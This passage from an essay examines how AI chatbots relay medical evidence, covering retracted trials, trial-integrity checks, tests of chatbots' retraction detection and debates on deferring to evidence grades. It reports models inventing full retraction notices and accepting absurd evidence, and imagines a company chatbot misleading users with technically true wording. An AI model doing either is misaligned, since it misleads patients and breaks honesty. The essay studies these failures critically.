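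Some of these changes would have happened whichever trials the team had removed, so the 16% is not the share of results that false data had distorted. Taking one trial in six out of a meta-analysis widens its confidence interval even if the removed trials were sound, and Xu and colleagues did not remove sound trials for comparison. This seems to matter, because the share of results that gained or lost significance was about the same whether the retractions involved problems with data (15.7%) or not (16.0%). Trials retracted for other reasons can also contain bad data, however, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of bad data.

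One example compares two drugs for preventing nausea after surgery. With all 19 trials, the risk ratio for nausea with droperidol compared with granisetron was 1.36 (1.05 to 1.77). Removing the retracted trials left only three, and the ratio fell to 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33). The original analysis favored granisetron, but the corrected one gave no good reason to prefer either drug.

The researchers also looked for guidelines that drew on the 68 worst-affected reviews, those in which removing retracted trials reversed a result or left no evidence. They found 157 guideline documents that had used evidence from these reviews. That number probably overstates the harm to patients because a guideline can cite a review without using the affected result. For example, the guideline that cited the nausea review didn't use its comparison of droperidol and granisetron.

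Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38%) appeared after the first retraction among their trials, so a simple check could have avoided the problem. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected following a retraction. An AI system that relies on a published review can therefore quote it accurately and still pass on a result from retracted trials.

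### What the spreadsheets showed

Retractions cover only the problems that somebody has found and a journal has acted on. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, looked for false data in all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020 (Carlisle, 2020, *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*). For 153 of them he obtained individual patient data, the spreadsheet with a row for each participant. He called a trial a "zombie" if its false data were bad enough that he thought a journal would have retracted it.

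| | Trials | False data found | "Zombie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With individual patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

A typical paper gave Carlisle about ten summary numbers for the patients' characteristics at the start of the trial, whereas a typical spreadsheet had more than 4,500 cells. Inventing thousands of plausible measurements is much harder than inventing a plausible average. When Carlisle sorted the 536 patients in one spreadsheet by age, height and weight, he found copied blocks of data. The journal had already published that trial, after he himself had edited it through five revisions.

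But the two groups of trials weren't comparable. At first, Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when a trial made him suspicious. From 2019 the journal asked for them routinely, but only from authors in seven countries that submitted many trials. So the 44% isn't an estimate of how common false data is in medicine. Comparing trials from before and after the policy change is more informative. The share with spreadsheets rose from 5% to 65%, and the share in which he found false data rose from 4% to 29%. His statistical analysis linked the increase in detected false data to the spreadsheets, not to the later date.

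Carlisle acknowledges that the classification is his own opinion, and that he may have looked harder at trials from countries he already distrusted. His "false" category also included miscalculations and other innocent errors.

Even specialists in research integrity have quoted these figures too broadly. Bero writes that more than 40% of trial manuscripts submitted to the journal probably contained false patient data, and Wilkinson and colleagues say that 26% of submitted trials were problematic. Both figures apply only to the 153 trials with spreadsheets. For all submissions, the figures are 14% and 8%. These are surely too low, because Carlisle could hardly check most of the trials.

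Medical Brief reports that most of the "zombie" trials Carlisle rejected had appeared in other journals within about three years. A reviewer or chatbot that finds one of these trials will usually have only the published summary. When Carlisle had only the summary, he detected false data 2% of the time.

### INSPECT-SR

Wilkinson and colleagues developed INSPECT-SR to give reviewers a standard way to check whether a randomised trial is trustworthy. They began with 76 possible checks from earlier research and a survey of experts, tried them on 50 Cochrane reviews, and kept 21 after two rounds of voting and a series of meetings.

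| Domain | Number of checks | Examples of what reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Notices after publication | 3 | A retraction of this trial, or notices about the team's other work |
| Conduct, governance and transparency | 5 | Late or missing registration, implausibly fast recruitment |
| Text and figures | 2 | Copied tables, manipulated images |
| Results | 11 | Implausible patient characteristics, impossible averages, totals that don't match |

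Some of these checks are arithmetic. Suppose a trial reports that 20 patients rated their pain in whole numbers, with an average of 3.47. The ratings would have to add up to 69.4, but a sum of whole numbers must be a whole number, so the average is wrong. Other checks depend on probability. One trial that Carlisle classed as a zombie without seeing its spreadsheet reported 32 counts of patients, all of them even. If odd and even counts were equally likely and independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 2³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion.

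Most of the checks need judgement, and there is no formula for combining them. The reviewer rates each domain as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns, and the overall rating is normally at least as severe as the worst domain's. Wilkinson and colleagues want two people to do this for every eligible trial before anyone assesses risk of bias. They would exclude trials with serious concerns, and run the analysis with and without trials with some concerns.

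In the HIV review, the team kept a trial with arithmetical errors and deducted half a level for it. With INSPECT-SR, they would first have assessed whether the trial's data could be trusted at all. If they had answered "some concerns", readers would have seen the result for deaths both with and without that trial.

The definition above comes from Cochrane's policy for managing potentially problematic studies. Cochrane also provides templates that reviewers can use to report concerns to journals. Neither the definition nor INSPECT-SR requires proof of fraud. Reviewers usually can't rule out an honest error, and a review needs to leave out worthless data whatever the cause.

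In a trial run with 40 users, the checks took a median of 45 minutes per study. At that rate, two people who each checked all 40 trials in a review would need about 60 hours in total. It is unclear how many invented trials INSPECT-SR would catch. Almost all the users thought their own judgements were reasonable, but that doesn't show the judgements were accurate. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against using retractions to measure accuracy, since journals retract inconsistently.

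### How an AI answer loses a retraction

Journals publish a retraction notice as a separate document after the article. For the trials in VITALITY, the median delay was 21 months. If a language model's training text predates the notice, all it contains about the study is the article and what people wrote when they believed the findings.

A model trained on text written after a paper's retraction may still fail to identify the paper as retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, suggests that training data probably mentions famous retractions several times. Models may not retain this information, or may store it in a way that they can't connect to the paper's title and abstract.

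A tool that searches for papers can also miss a retraction notice if its stored copy of the abstract predates the retraction. The computer scientist Debora Weber-Wulff says in Horizons' *AI doesn't recognise when an article has been retracted* that journals and universities are also reluctant to mark retracted work properly. If they don't mark it, even an up-to-date copy may not show the retraction.

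### Tests of chatbots and research tools

In 2025, Thelwall and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT would mention a retraction unprompted. They chose 217 papers that had attracted a lot of public attention and that journals had retracted or critics had seriously questioned. They gave ChatGPT each title and abstract and asked it to rate the paper's quality, 30 times per paper. Khedkar reports in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* that none of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or serious concerns about the paper. According to Horizons, 190 of the papers got ratings at or near "world leading" or "internationally excellent".

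The team also asked ChatGPT whether particular claims from the papers were true. It judged them true, partly true or consistent with research almost two-thirds of the time, and false only 1% of the time. Some of the positive answers may have been right, because a paper retracted for plagiarism can still make correct claims. The team used GPT-4o mini, a small model, and didn't ask it about retractions. Those conditions are realistic for a student who pastes in an abstract, but the results are weak evidence about a stronger model that searches the web.

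In a 2026 test, Thelwall took 161 of the papers, all retracted before October 2023, and asked three open-weight models without search access whether each had been retracted. GPT-OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. They mostly recognised the same few papers, and all three missed 125 of the 161. When a model correctly identified a retraction, its explanation was usually wrong.

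When Thelwall gave the models titles and abstracts from other papers, they falsely claimed a retraction in 28 of nearly 49,000 answers, or about 0.06%. But sound papers are so much more common than retracted ones that false alarms could still outnumber correct flags. If 10 papers in 10,000 were retracted, a model with this false-alarm rate and GPT-OSS's hit rate would flag about two of them, along with six sound papers. For some false claims in his tests, the model made up a complete retraction notice, including accusations of plagiarism.

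Three papers in the comparison set turned out to be retracted, and each had "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. When given the full text, the models identified the retraction in eight of nine cases. So models can usually report a retraction if the text they are given includes the label.

Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which were retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else on Retraction Watch's list. Another 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted, and the rest were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's other papers as retracted, but only about 4.5% of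 those by his namesakes.

That pattern suggests the chatbots were partly guessing from the author's record. A human reviewer may also treat an author's earlier retractions as a reason to look more closely, and INSPECT-SR includes a check for them, but the reviewer then examines the paper itself. When the researchers repeated the test on seven chatbots three months later, some answers had changed to phrases such as "worth double-checking". Metze considers such warnings useless in practice, and they would be if a chatbot attached them to most of the list.

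*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), by Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of products. Between June and September 2025 they tested the free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked the tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether the paper had been retracted and why. They counted a tool as handling a paper correctly only if all five answers passed.

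| Tool | Papers handled correctly (of 15) | Papers that appeared in an overview or list without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools at the bottom are the ones sold specifically for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that several of them rely on databases that aren't regularly updated with retractions, though the test couldn't confirm this. Asking a question twice could also change the result. For Consensus, the two answers got different marks about a quarter of the time.

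Fifteen papers are too few to rank the tools with confidence. ChatGPT 5's score of 8 out of 15 has a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 75%, which includes the scores of ChatGPT 4, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. The right-hand column is also hard to interpret, because a tool passed if it never found the paper. The gap between scores of eight and zero is large enough to take seriously, but paid versions may do better, and all the companies have had a year to fix the problem.

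### Models given absurd evidence

A retraction check can't identify a fraudulent trial that nobody has exposed, so it matters whether a model would detect a problem in the data. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested an extreme case. They took 203 of Polzak and colleagues' MedEvidence questions and replaced the real treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug. They left the rest of each trial report unchanged. This produced 809 altered questions.

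Nine models answered the questions, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. Without the trial reports, the models often chose "uncertain". With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that would have been correct for the real treatment. One model calculated how many patients in the "ladder" group had started HIV treatment. Another assumed that a "SIM card" was a flat, absorbable material. One model questioned an article in which cocaine was part of an HIV regimen, but such objections were rare once the models had evidence to read.

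Telling the models to be sceptical helped little. On average, each model then chose "uncertain" at most 13 percentage points more often for the altered trials than for the real ones. The researchers also gave two smaller models warnings from a separate detector that flagged implausible evidence. These models showed more awareness of the problem in their reasoning but still tended to follow the evidence.

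The models' answers are partly defensible, because the question was about what these studies found, and a medical student in an exam might also go along with a silly premise. Mo and colleagues accept that following the supplied evidence is usually desirable. But a patient who asked about a treatment would read the reply as medical advice. The test also probably understates how hard real fraud is to detect. The Elgazzar trial concerned a real drug and a real disease, so a model that had learned to reject absurd premises, such as the bowling balls, would have had no reason to reject it. Training models to distrust every surprising result would make them dismiss genuine discoveries too.

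### What developers could do

The easiest remedy is for the system to look up every paper it cites in a live database such as Retraction Watch, Crossref or PubMed just before it answers. Ordinary software can do this by matching the paper's identifier, so the result doesn't depend on the model's memory. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that research tools should exclude retracted papers or flag them clearly, and that general chatbots should flag them rather than hide them, since a user may be asking about the history of a discredited claim.

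The lookup has to cover the trials inside a review as well as the review itself. A chatbot can check on the day of the question, so it would catch retractions that came after the review was published. Such retractions affected most of the reviews in VITALITY. To do this, the chatbot needs a list of the included trials, which some reviews give only in a supplementary file.

Once the system has identified a trial as retracted, it can remove the trial, pool the rest again and rerate the evidence. The data for this are often available, since Xu and colleagues could exactly reproduce 95% of the meta-analyses they tried. But whoever reruns an analysis can also change it in other ways. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* describes a favourable review that was rerun without the Elgazzar trial. The reviewers reported that their results were largely unaffected, but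 they had also added data from three new studies and dropped another, without declaring either change. The system should therefore report the result of removing the retracted trial before it changes anything else.

Rerunning an analysis is useful even when no trial is under suspicion. A program can leave out each trial in turn and show whether the conclusion depends on any one of them. This limits the damage a single undetected fraud could do, but it gives much less protection when several invented trials agree with one another, as could easily have happened with the 16 retracted trials in the nausea analysis.

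Automated integrity checks are promising when they rely on calculation, such as the check that catches the impossible average of 3.47. Language models have not been shown to be capable of the other checks. When Thelwall used his three models to check published articles for clear errors of method, Gemma 3 flagged at least 97% of the articles in every journal, which would not help reviewers choose what to read.

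Other detectors rely on clues outside the data. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to use a paper's title, abstract, authors, affiliations and journal to judge whether it should be retracted, and to consider the reputations of the journal and authors. This could help find papers by people whom journals have already caught. But it would also count against an honest newcomer at a little-known hospital, and it would have favoured a prolific author like Boldt before his first retraction. Fraudsters can also adapt to detection tools. Wilkinson and colleagues expect INSPECT-SR to deter more fake trials than it helps people write, but they call for research on whether forgers could use language models to get round it.

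None of these remedies removes fraud that is still undetected. Carlisle's spreadsheets come closest, but a chatbot seldom has access to them. What it can do is say which checks it has made and avoid calling the evidence "verified". For ivermectin, a system that had run the database check might answer:

> The evidence does not show that ivermectin reduces deaths from COVID-19. A 2026 meta-analysis found a risk ratio of 0.94 (95% interval 0.74 to 1.20) among hospital patients, so a modest benefit or a modest harm is still possible. Some early reviews reported far fewer deaths with ivermectin, but they included an Egyptian trial that its host site withdrew in July 2021 because of plagiarism and anomalies in the data. This system checked the trials in the 2026 analysis against a retraction database today, but that check cannot detect false data that nobody has reported.

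## Whether reporting a grade makes an answer truthful

A chatbot can check every trial it cites against a retraction database and still repeat a false result, because some frauds remain undiscovered. It would be harsh to call that answer untruthful. An answer is defensibly truthful if the system reached and worded it by a procedure that can be justified, even if the claim later proves wrong. Supporters of deference hold that reporting a published grade is such a procedure. Their argument has five premises:

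1. A competent and current synthesis of the question exists.
2. Its grade reflects how strong the evidence is.
3. The synthesis addresses the question that the person asked.
4. The answer reports the conclusion and the grade accurately.
5. An answer that meets these four conditions is defensibly truthful.

Each premise can be true even if the treatment doesn't work or the programme fails. The argument is a defence of how the system reached its answer, so it depends on when a false statement is excusable.

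### Falsehoods and negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI system truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it believes. Nobody knows all the truths, so a rule against every falsehood would punish systems for unavoidable mistakes. The paper's proposed standard therefore targets negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such.

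Whether a statement is negligent depends on the information the system had, how well AI at the time could understand the subject, and the field's standards of evidence. Relying on an outside source is not negligent if there were good reasons to believe it. Otherwise, the developer or whoever instructed the system is at fault.

Suppose a chatbot reports that two doses of Shanchol reduce cholera over one year, a finding that Cochrane reviewers rated as high certainty, and later trials show that they don't. The statement was false but not negligent. Now suppose a chatbot says without qualification that early HIV treatment raises the risk of cryptococcal IRIS, and a large trial later confirms it. That statement was true, but an evaluator could still have faulted it when the chatbot made it. Evans and colleagues would allow evaluators to reject a statement that is more than 50% likely to be true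 if its wording suggests much more confidence than the evidence supports.

The standard also becomes stricter as AI improves. A model without web access could not find a trial published after its training. Many products can now search for one in seconds, so reporting an old grade without warning about newer trials is harder to excuse.

Evans and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty, which means asserting only what one believes. They doubt honesty alone would be enough, partly because it is unclear what a language model believes and partly because training could reward a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods. Deference is easier to check than honesty. If a model says a Cochrane team rated the evidence very low, anyone can check that by opening the review, without examining the inside of the model.

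### A true report that misleads

An answer can correctly report that a review rates the evidence for a treatment low and still mislead, because a reader may conclude that the treatment's effect is doubtful when it is not.

In their HIV review, Eshun-Wilson and colleagues rated the evidence on deaths as low-certainty, although their pooled estimate pointed towards more deaths with early treatment. A patient who was accurately told that "the evidence for extra deaths is low-certainty", and nothing more, might conclude that early treatment is probably safe.

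Some reviews warn readers not to misread a low rating. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine Learning-Enhanced Methods for Pulmonary Hypertension* explains that low or very low certainty "does not mean the findings are incorrect", but that the evidence isn't yet reliable enough to change clinical practice. A chatbot that copied only the rating would leave out that explanation.

A company could exploit the ambiguity. If a user asked whether its product causes headaches, its chatbot might reply that there is "only low-certainty evidence" of this, which could be true even if headaches were likely. The standard against negligent falsehoods would not prohibit this reply, because it covers only false statements. Evans and colleagues use the term "broadly truthful" for systems that also avoid misleading people with true statements, but they consider that notion too vague to enforce at first.

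"Truthful AI" suggests that users can protect themselves by asking follow-up questions, a method it calls truthfulness amplification. For example, a user could ask whether a day of independent research would change their mind. Someone told that the evidence for a claim is low-certainty could ask, "Does that mean it probably isn't true?" The chatbot would have to answer no or state a falsehood that is easy to check. But this only helps people who suspect they have misunderstood.

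The argument therefore needs a stronger fourth premise. An accurate report has to convey what the grade implies about the effect as well as the grade itself. For deaths, the answer could be:

> Early HIV treatment may increase deaths in people with cryptococcal meningitis. The four trials suggest this, but they have weaknesses, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The "low certainty" rating does not mean that early treatment is safe.

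### How soon a review goes out of date

The statement that a Cochrane team rated the evidence on IRIS very low in 2018 will always be true, but someone who asks about treatment wants to know the current evidence.

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, published between 1995 and 2005, to see when each needed an update. The researchers counted a review as needing one if a main result or a result on deaths had gained or lost statistical significance, if an effect had changed in size by at least half, or if new information, such as a newly discovered harm, would affect a doctor's decision.

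One of these signals had appeared within 5.5 years of publication for half of the reviews (95% interval 4.6 to 7.6), within two years for 23%, and by the day of publication for 7%. The Cochrane review of HIV treatment is now about eight years old, so it has passed the median.

Reviews went out of date faster when the studies in them had disagreed, with a signal appearing at about twice the rate (hazard ratio 2.15, interval 1.12 to 4.11). Reviews on cardiovascular topics went out of date even faster. A grade is therefore most likely to be out of date on the questions where a reader most needs one.

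These figures come from a period when researchers published less, and the people who judged whether a review needed updating were not specialists in its subject. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate that reviews stay current for just under three years in fields where researchers publish a lot. It also cites a finding that half of Cochrane's reviews appeared more than two years after their protocols.

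Supporters of deference can reply that a chatbot doesn't need a fully current review if it looks for later studies. In the 2007 figures, 11% of the reviews had reached a signal that they needed updating within two years of the end of their literature search. A developer could require a search for newer trials whenever the review's own search is more than a year or two old, and the chatbot could name any it found without rerating the evidence. But if a new trial is larger than all the earlier ones combined, mentioning it is not enough, because the old grade no longer describes the evidence.

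### Whether grades predict which results last

The second premise can mean two things. If a grade only describes known weaknesses, it is accurate when the reviewers have described them correctly. But readers also expect a grade to predict that "high certainty" results will survive new studies and that "very low" ones will often change.

Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, tested this with a version of GRADE that American review centres use. They took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had rated high, each with more than eight trials, and compiled files of the evidence available at earlier points, such as after the first four or six trials. Professional reviewers graded 160 of these files without knowing the final results. The team then checked whether each early estimate was close to the final one and had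 the same statistical significance.

An earlier survey had asked 208 experts how often they expected results with each grade to remain stable. They expected at least 86% of results graded "high" to remain stable, but only 71% to 76% did, depending on how strictly the team defined stability. They expected at most 33% of results graded "insufficient", the scheme's lowest grade, to remain stable, but 54% did even under the strictest definition.

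The team also calculated a C index, which is roughly the chance that an early result that remained stable had a better grade than one that didn't. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The index was between 0.56 and 0.58, so knowing the grade hardly helped to predict which of two results would remain stable.

That is a serious finding for a scheme meant to convey reliability, and two of the investigators belong to the GRADE Working Group. But only 17 of the 160 files received a high grade, so the 71% has an interval of roughly 45% to 90%, which includes the 86% that the experts expected. Every body of evidence in the sample also eventually earned a high rating, so the study excluded questions on which trials kept contradicting one another, where weak early results would probably change most. The final estimates also included the early trials, which makes the early and final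 results more similar.

In *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues (2024) avoided some of these problems by comparing 150 Cochrane reviews with later editions that included new data.

| Original grade | Reviews | Same direction and significance after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 75.6% |
| Low | 48 | 64.6% |
| Very low | 28 | 75.0% |

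Results graded "high" held up well here, and their estimates changed by a median factor of only 1.06. Among the lower grades, the rating barely predicted which results would last, and "very low" results held up about as often as "moderate" ones.

However, a result can be stable without being accurate. The interval around the IRIS estimate runs from half to 25 times the risk. One more small trial would probably leave the interval on both sides of 1, which is no change in significance under the study's criteria. The ratio might still fall from 3.56 to 1.5, which matters a great deal to a patient. Some of the stability of very low ratings may therefore come from evidence too weak to show a significant effect before or after the update.

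Evidence can also be stable because every study shares the same flaw. In *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence represents true effects*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues reason that estimates that remain stable over time are likely to be true, which is a sensible working assumption. But if patients in every trial of a painkiller can tell whether they received the drug, new trials will keep showing the same exaggerated benefit.

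An earlier comparison, Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues' *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence* (2022), examined whether the grades themselves changed. The odds of a low or very low rating rising to moderate or high were about twice the odds of a moderate or high rating moving down. No high or moderate rating fell to very low. Yet effect sizes did not differ systematically between weaker and stronger evidence, and the direction of the effect reversed in only six of the 192 reviews with usable estimates.

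Together, these studies support the second premise for "high" ratings but weaken it for all lower ones. A chatbot can reasonably tell readers to rely on a high rating, but it has no good basis for implying that a result rated moderate is much more likely to last than one rated very low. It should present the lower grades as a list of known weaknesses, such as few patients or unblinded assessors, because reviewers can identify those weaknesses correctly even if the grade predicts little.

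### Medical practices that trials overturned

Critics of grading can also point to medical reversals, in which a good trial later shows that a widely adopted practice doesn't help or does harm. Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) searched more than 3,000 trials in three leading journals and catalogued 396 reversals. Tayebi Arasteh took the overturned practices in his test of language models from this catalogue.

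Not all of those practices had carried GRADE ratings of high, so the catalogue is less damaging than it would otherwise be. The high grades in that test came from the study, not from GRADE raters. Doctors often adopt a practice because it makes biological sense or because it worked in observational studies, and GRADE starts observational evidence lower for that reason.

In the 1980s, doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because the drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats that often precede sudden death. In a randomised trial published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. A GRADE rater might have called the earlier evidence on extra heartbeats strong, but would have lowered the grade by at least one level for indirectness when rating it as evidence on deaths, because those studies measured only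 heartbeats.

So the reversals are better evidence against deferring to established practice than against deferring to grades. They also aren't enough to calculate how often a high rating is wrong, because the catalogue lists practices that failed but not how many well-supported practices passed a similar test. They do show that an answer should never report "high certainty" as "proven".

### Whether the review answers the question asked

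In January 2023, Cochrane published an update of *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* by Jefferson and colleagues. One comparison was between people in the community who were asked or encouraged to wear masks and people who weren't. The risk ratio for flu-like or COVID-like illness was 0.95, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.09. The reviewers rated the certainty moderate and wrote that wearing masks probably makes little or no difference.

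Many commentators interpreted the Cochrane review as showing that masks don't work. In March, Karla Soares-Weiser, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, called that interpretation inaccurate and misleading. She explained that the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive. Because of limitations in the trials, the review could not settle whether wearing a mask reduces a person's own risk.

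The two questions can have different answers because many people who are offered masks don't wear them. In the largest of the trials, in villages in Bangladesh, proper mask-wearing rose from about 13% to 42%. Suppose that wearing a mask cuts a person's risk by 30% and doesn't protect anyone else. The expected ratio in such a trial would be:

(1 − 0.42 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.13 × 0.30) ≈ 0.91

That is well inside the interval from 0.84 to 1.09, so the pooled result is compatible with both a useful benefit for someone who wears a mask all the time and no benefit.

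A chatbot that met every other condition could have failed on this one. It could have found the latest Cochrane review, copied the conclusion word for word and attached the correct grade. A nurse asking "Should I wear a mask on the bus?" would have received an answer to a health department's question. The remedy is to name the question that the review studied:

> A 2023 Cochrane review of community trials found that promoting mask-wearing probably makes little or no difference to how many people get a flu-like illness (moderate certainty). Many people in those trials did not wear their masks consistently, so Cochrane's editor-in-chief considers the results inconclusive. The review does not settle whether a mask protects someone who wears it.

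The case also shows that deferring to "Cochrane" can be ambiguous, because the reviewers wrote "probably little or no difference" and the editor wrote "inconclusive". Those phrases belong to different levels of GRADE's standard wording, so a chatbot that reported only one of them would be taking a side.

### Official bodies and transparent methods

Some developers may prefer to defer to a government agency, which covers more questions than Cochrane and writes for the public. For years, the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stated that vaccines do not cause autism. On 19 November 2025, the CDC rewrote the page to call that claim not evidence-based, on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It kept the old heading, with an asterisk, because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee.

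A chatbot that deferred to the CDC would have given opposite impressions on consecutive days, with no large new study in between, while one that deferred to a published method would have had no reason to change its answer. In a 2021 Cochrane review of vaccines against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, Di Pietrantonj and colleagues pooled two cohort studies with about 1.2 million children. They found a ratio for autism of 0.93, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.01, and rated the certainty of the evidence moderate.

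The CDC's new reasoning is also a good example of a statement that is hard to fault literally but leaves a false impression. No study can rule out every possible harm. Researchers can only set a limit on how large it might be, and in the Cochrane review the upper limit was a 1% increase in risk. "Not ruled out" would describe a possible 1% increase and a possible doubling equally well. A graded answer can do better:

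Studies of about 1.2 million children found no increase in autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. A 2021 Cochrane review rated this evidence moderate, and its estimate does not rule out a very small increase, but nothing larger. The result applies only to this vaccine, not to all infant vaccines. In November 2025 the CDC stopped endorsing the statement that vaccines do not cause autism, but it did not base that change on a new graded review.

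A chatbot that applied the Cochrane result to all vaccines would repeat the mistake that commentators made about masks. It would need other reviews to answer questions about other vaccines.

The distinction between a body and a method isn't absolute, because every method needs a body to carry it out. Governments can cut a clearinghouse's funding, as the US government did in education, and an organisation can appoint reviewers who share a view. Evans and colleagues similarly worry that, under their own proposal, political interests could capture whoever judges what counts as true and use the role for propaganda or censorship. They recommend marking many judgements as provisional, publishing the reasoning in detail and not binding later judges too closely to precedent.

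Under GRADE, a biased team could still rate the autism evidence very low, but it would have to publish its reasons for each downgrade. The CDC's page gave readers no comparable list. Deference is defensible more because readers can check the reasons than because of the institution's standing.

### How a reader can choose among experts

Most readers can't check the deductions themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He suggests five sources of evidence:

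- the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- whether other experts agree
- what people who assess experts think of them, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

On vaccines and autism, a chatbot could give both the agency's reason and the Cochrane team's, note which groups agree with each, and mention any political pressure or commercial interest. The studies of updated reviews show that GRADE has a good track record at the top of its scale and a poor one below it. Most official web pages have no similar track record.

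Goldman warns against simply counting experts. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, they add nothing to his testimony. Followers add weight only if they would have been at least somewhat less likely to agree had he been wrong. Likewise, a chatbot that finds ten health websites repeating one Cochrane review has only one piece of evidence. In *When Experts Disagree*, David Coady (2006) replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and gives a qualified defence of counting experts. Followers who are good at choosing whom to follow do provide some evidence. But on either view, a chatbot shouldn't treat ten copies of a review as ten independent reviews.

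### When a model should disagree with a review

The harder case is a model that has read the trials and disagrees with the reviewers. In *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski (2012) argues that if we conscientiously judge that someone is more likely than we are to find the truth on a question, that person's belief should replace our own reasons. She argues that weighing the belief alongside those reasons would make us less accurate, because our judgement is weaker.

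Suppose a review's conclusions are right 90% of the time and a model's are right 75% of the time, each question has two possible answers, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 30% of questions, with the review right on 22.5% and the model right on 7.5%, so the review is right in three out of four disagreements. A model that overrode the review every time they disagreed would be right 75% of the time, instead of the 90% it would reach by always adopting the review's conclusions.

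Critics object that Zagzebski's rule asks people to set aside too much. Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that people whose own reasons no longer count cannot tell when an authority says something outrageous. She would treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is strong evidence but doesn't override people's other reasons. Christoph Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, adds that a good authority should help people understand a subject as well as hold true beliefs about it. A grade alone would not help them understand it, though a grade given with its reasons might.

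The disagreement matters less in practice if a model dissents only for reasons of a particular kind. The calculation assumes that the model knows nothing about a question except that it disagrees. That changes once it finds a documented defect in the review, such as:

- a journal has retracted a trial that carries much of the weight
- a new trial is larger than all the included ones combined
- the reviewers swapped two groups or made another error in arithmetic
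- the search missed an eligible study, as otto-SR's rerun suggests many do
- the review studied a different question from the one the person asked

Each of these is a reason to expect the review to be wrong more often than usual on that question, and another person can confirm most of them in a few minutes. Zagzebski's condition would then fail, because nobody could conscientiously judge the uncorrected review more reliable than a corrected one.

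A general impression that the reviewers were too cautious is much weaker grounds for disagreeing with them. Polzak and colleagues found that models were least accurate where reviewers' verdicts were uncertain, so a model that reads "uncertain" as "higher" is more likely to be repeating a known error than to have noticed something the reviewers missed. That could change as models improve. Evans and colleagues point out that evaluators who understand a subject less well than the AI they are judging must either penalise true claims that they can't verify or take the system's word for them. A rule of strict deference to reviews would also penalise true claims, and would hold a better model down to the reviewers' level. Developers could loosen the rule when tests show that a model is usually right when it disagrees with reviews.

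A model that has found a serious defect in the evidence should report it. If it reported the grade but omitted that a trial had been retracted, each sentence would be true, but the answer would mislead, and the developer could no longer claim good reasons for relying on the source. The omission would also be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's wish that Claude follow the evidence even when official bodies disagree.

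### Reporting both judgements

Evans and colleagues would let an AI system contradict a consensus if it does so without undue confidence. They also suggest that it might have to state what the consensus is whenever it dissents. Applied to grades, this means giving the published judgement first, then the model's own, with the reason for the difference. The comparison of two drugs for nausea after surgery, in which most of the trials were later retracted, is a case for firm dissent:

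A published review found more nausea with droperidol than with granisetron. That result is no longer reliable, because journals have retracted 16 of the review's 19 trials. Researchers reran the analysis with the other three and found a risk ratio of 0.94 (95% interval 0.67 to 1.33), which gives no good reason to prefer either drug.

For IRIS, the model has no documented defect to report, only a reading of the same trials. It could still help a patient by giving the direction of the evidence, in weaker terms:

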